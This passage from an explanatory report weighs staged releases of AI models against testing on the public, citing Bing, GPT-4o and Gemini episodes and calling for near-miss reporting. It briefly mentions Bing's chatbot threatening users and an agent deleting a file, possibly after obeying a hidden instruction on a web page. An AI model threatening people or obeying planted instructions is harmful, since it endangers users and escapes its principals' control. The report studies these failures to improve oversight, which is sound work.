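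An estimate of the harm prevented should subtract any harm caused by correcting or withdrawing the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries. They suggest that developers warn customers in their contracts that access may change suddenly, prepare fallback systems, and keep a list of critical customers who could retain access during a restriction. Restricting a version that is only a few days old also does less harm, because fewer customers have built anything on it.

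### The dispute over testing on the public

Developers argue that some problems appear only in real use. Microsoft (2023) wrote in May that learning from the Bing preview had been "critical to our success" and to its ability to admit more people. In its post-mortem on GPT-4o, OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. Search Engine Land reported in early 2023 that Altman had openly described the tools of the time as "somewhat broken".

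Some episodes strongly support the developers' argument that they must release a model to find some of its defects. Anthropic's own staff and tests missed the bug that made Claude Code lose its reasoning in old sessions, and Tesla's fault appeared when drivers woke their cars from Sentry Mode in ordinary use. The argument is much weaker for Bing, Gemini and GPT-4o, where a short and fairly obvious internal test could have exposed the fault or employees had already noticed something wrong. Deployment simulation weakens it further, because a developer can now learn a lot from real conversations without giving the new model to anyone.

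The argument also doesn't explain why the tests were so large. A developer needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one session out of 10,000. A thousand people could provide that many in a month by using the model once a day. Microsoft admitted more than a million people to Bing's preview in two weeks. It had commercial reasons to move quickly, and the wish to find faults explains only a small part of that number.

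Critics object that the public bears the risk without having agreed to it. Mims (2023), in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*, called the spread of chatbots a massive experiment in which "we are the test subjects". This is only partly fair to Bing, because people joined a waitlist for what Microsoft called a preview. They had not agreed to be threatened, but they knew the product was unfinished. The objection applies better to AI Overviews, which Google's users could not turn off, and to the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI did not plan to announce. It is strongest for people who never used the product, such as the publishers whose headlines Apple rewrote. OpenAI now accepts part of this criticism. It wrote in its post-mortem that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle changes.

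Critics also argue that previews give false assurance. Microsoft's post of February 22 attributed the preview's growth to "strong and positive product feedback" and repeated that 71% of testers had given the new features a thumbs-up. It did not mention the hostile conversations, which had been in the news for a week. The post made the preview sound more reassuring than it was, but Microsoft knew about the fault and had already capped conversations. The GPT-4o test is better evidence for the critics, because its favorable result helped to override doubts among OpenAI's employees. Without an A/B test, OpenAI might have taken those doubts more seriously, or it might have launched sooner.

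Critics also point out that companies ignored warnings they already had. Digital Trends' Roach argued that OpenAI's reported warning to Microsoft about Bing "held water", given how soon Microsoft had to restrict the chatbot. The five episodes with earlier warnings make this the best-supported criticism. However, the correct warning is easy to pick out afterward. A large company receives many complaints before every launch, and some are wrong or concern faults that never become serious. To judge whether a company was careless, an outsider would need to know how many similar warnings it received and how often they were right, but no company has published those figures.

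Both sides could accept a small preview in which participants know they are testing and their complaints reach someone who can stop the release. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a company should do when a warning conflicts with a launch date.

### Faults that never became public

The episodes in the table are a sample biased toward faults that reached millions of people, because those become news. A fault that a company finds in a preview of 500 people may appear only in an internal report.

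Staging looks less effective than it is whenever the faults it misses are more visible than the faults it catches, and the difference can be very large. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 serious faults enter staged releases and the early stages catch 80 of them. If companies disclose one in 20 of the faults they catch, the public hears about four. If all 20 that escape become public, people know of 24 faults, and staging appears to have caught 17% of faults instead of 80%.

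Little is public about stopped releases. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra that August might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Others had quite possibly done so without telling anyone. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra first became known through a newspaper. The public might never have heard of it if nobody had been expecting the model.

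Some stages are also too short for outsiders to learn much from. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it first gave the model to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even if those organizations found a fault and OpenAI fixed it, few outsiders would have had time to notice.

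Secrecy can also make staging look more effective than it is. Some faults pass through every stage and never become public because users like them or can't recognize them. Companies also have a reason to publicize a launch they stopped for safety and to keep quiet about one that went ahead despite a warning. Secrecy probably hides more of staging's successes than its failures, because companies find and fix many defects in routine testing, but outsiders can't measure either.

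*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and public information, so they usually leave out an agent's reasoning, browser history and other sensitive records. Without those records, an investigator may know that an agent deleted a file but not whether it misunderstood the user, followed a hidden instruction on a web page or received a misleading error message. The paper recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and make them available to investigators.

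Ezell and colleagues note that aviation and other safety-critical industries collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. A fault that a company catches in a preview is a near miss. If developers reported each of these faults, along with the size of the rollout stage, how long detection took and why they stopped, outsiders could estimate how often staging works. For now, the closest figure is Waze's estimate for canary releases of its navigation app.
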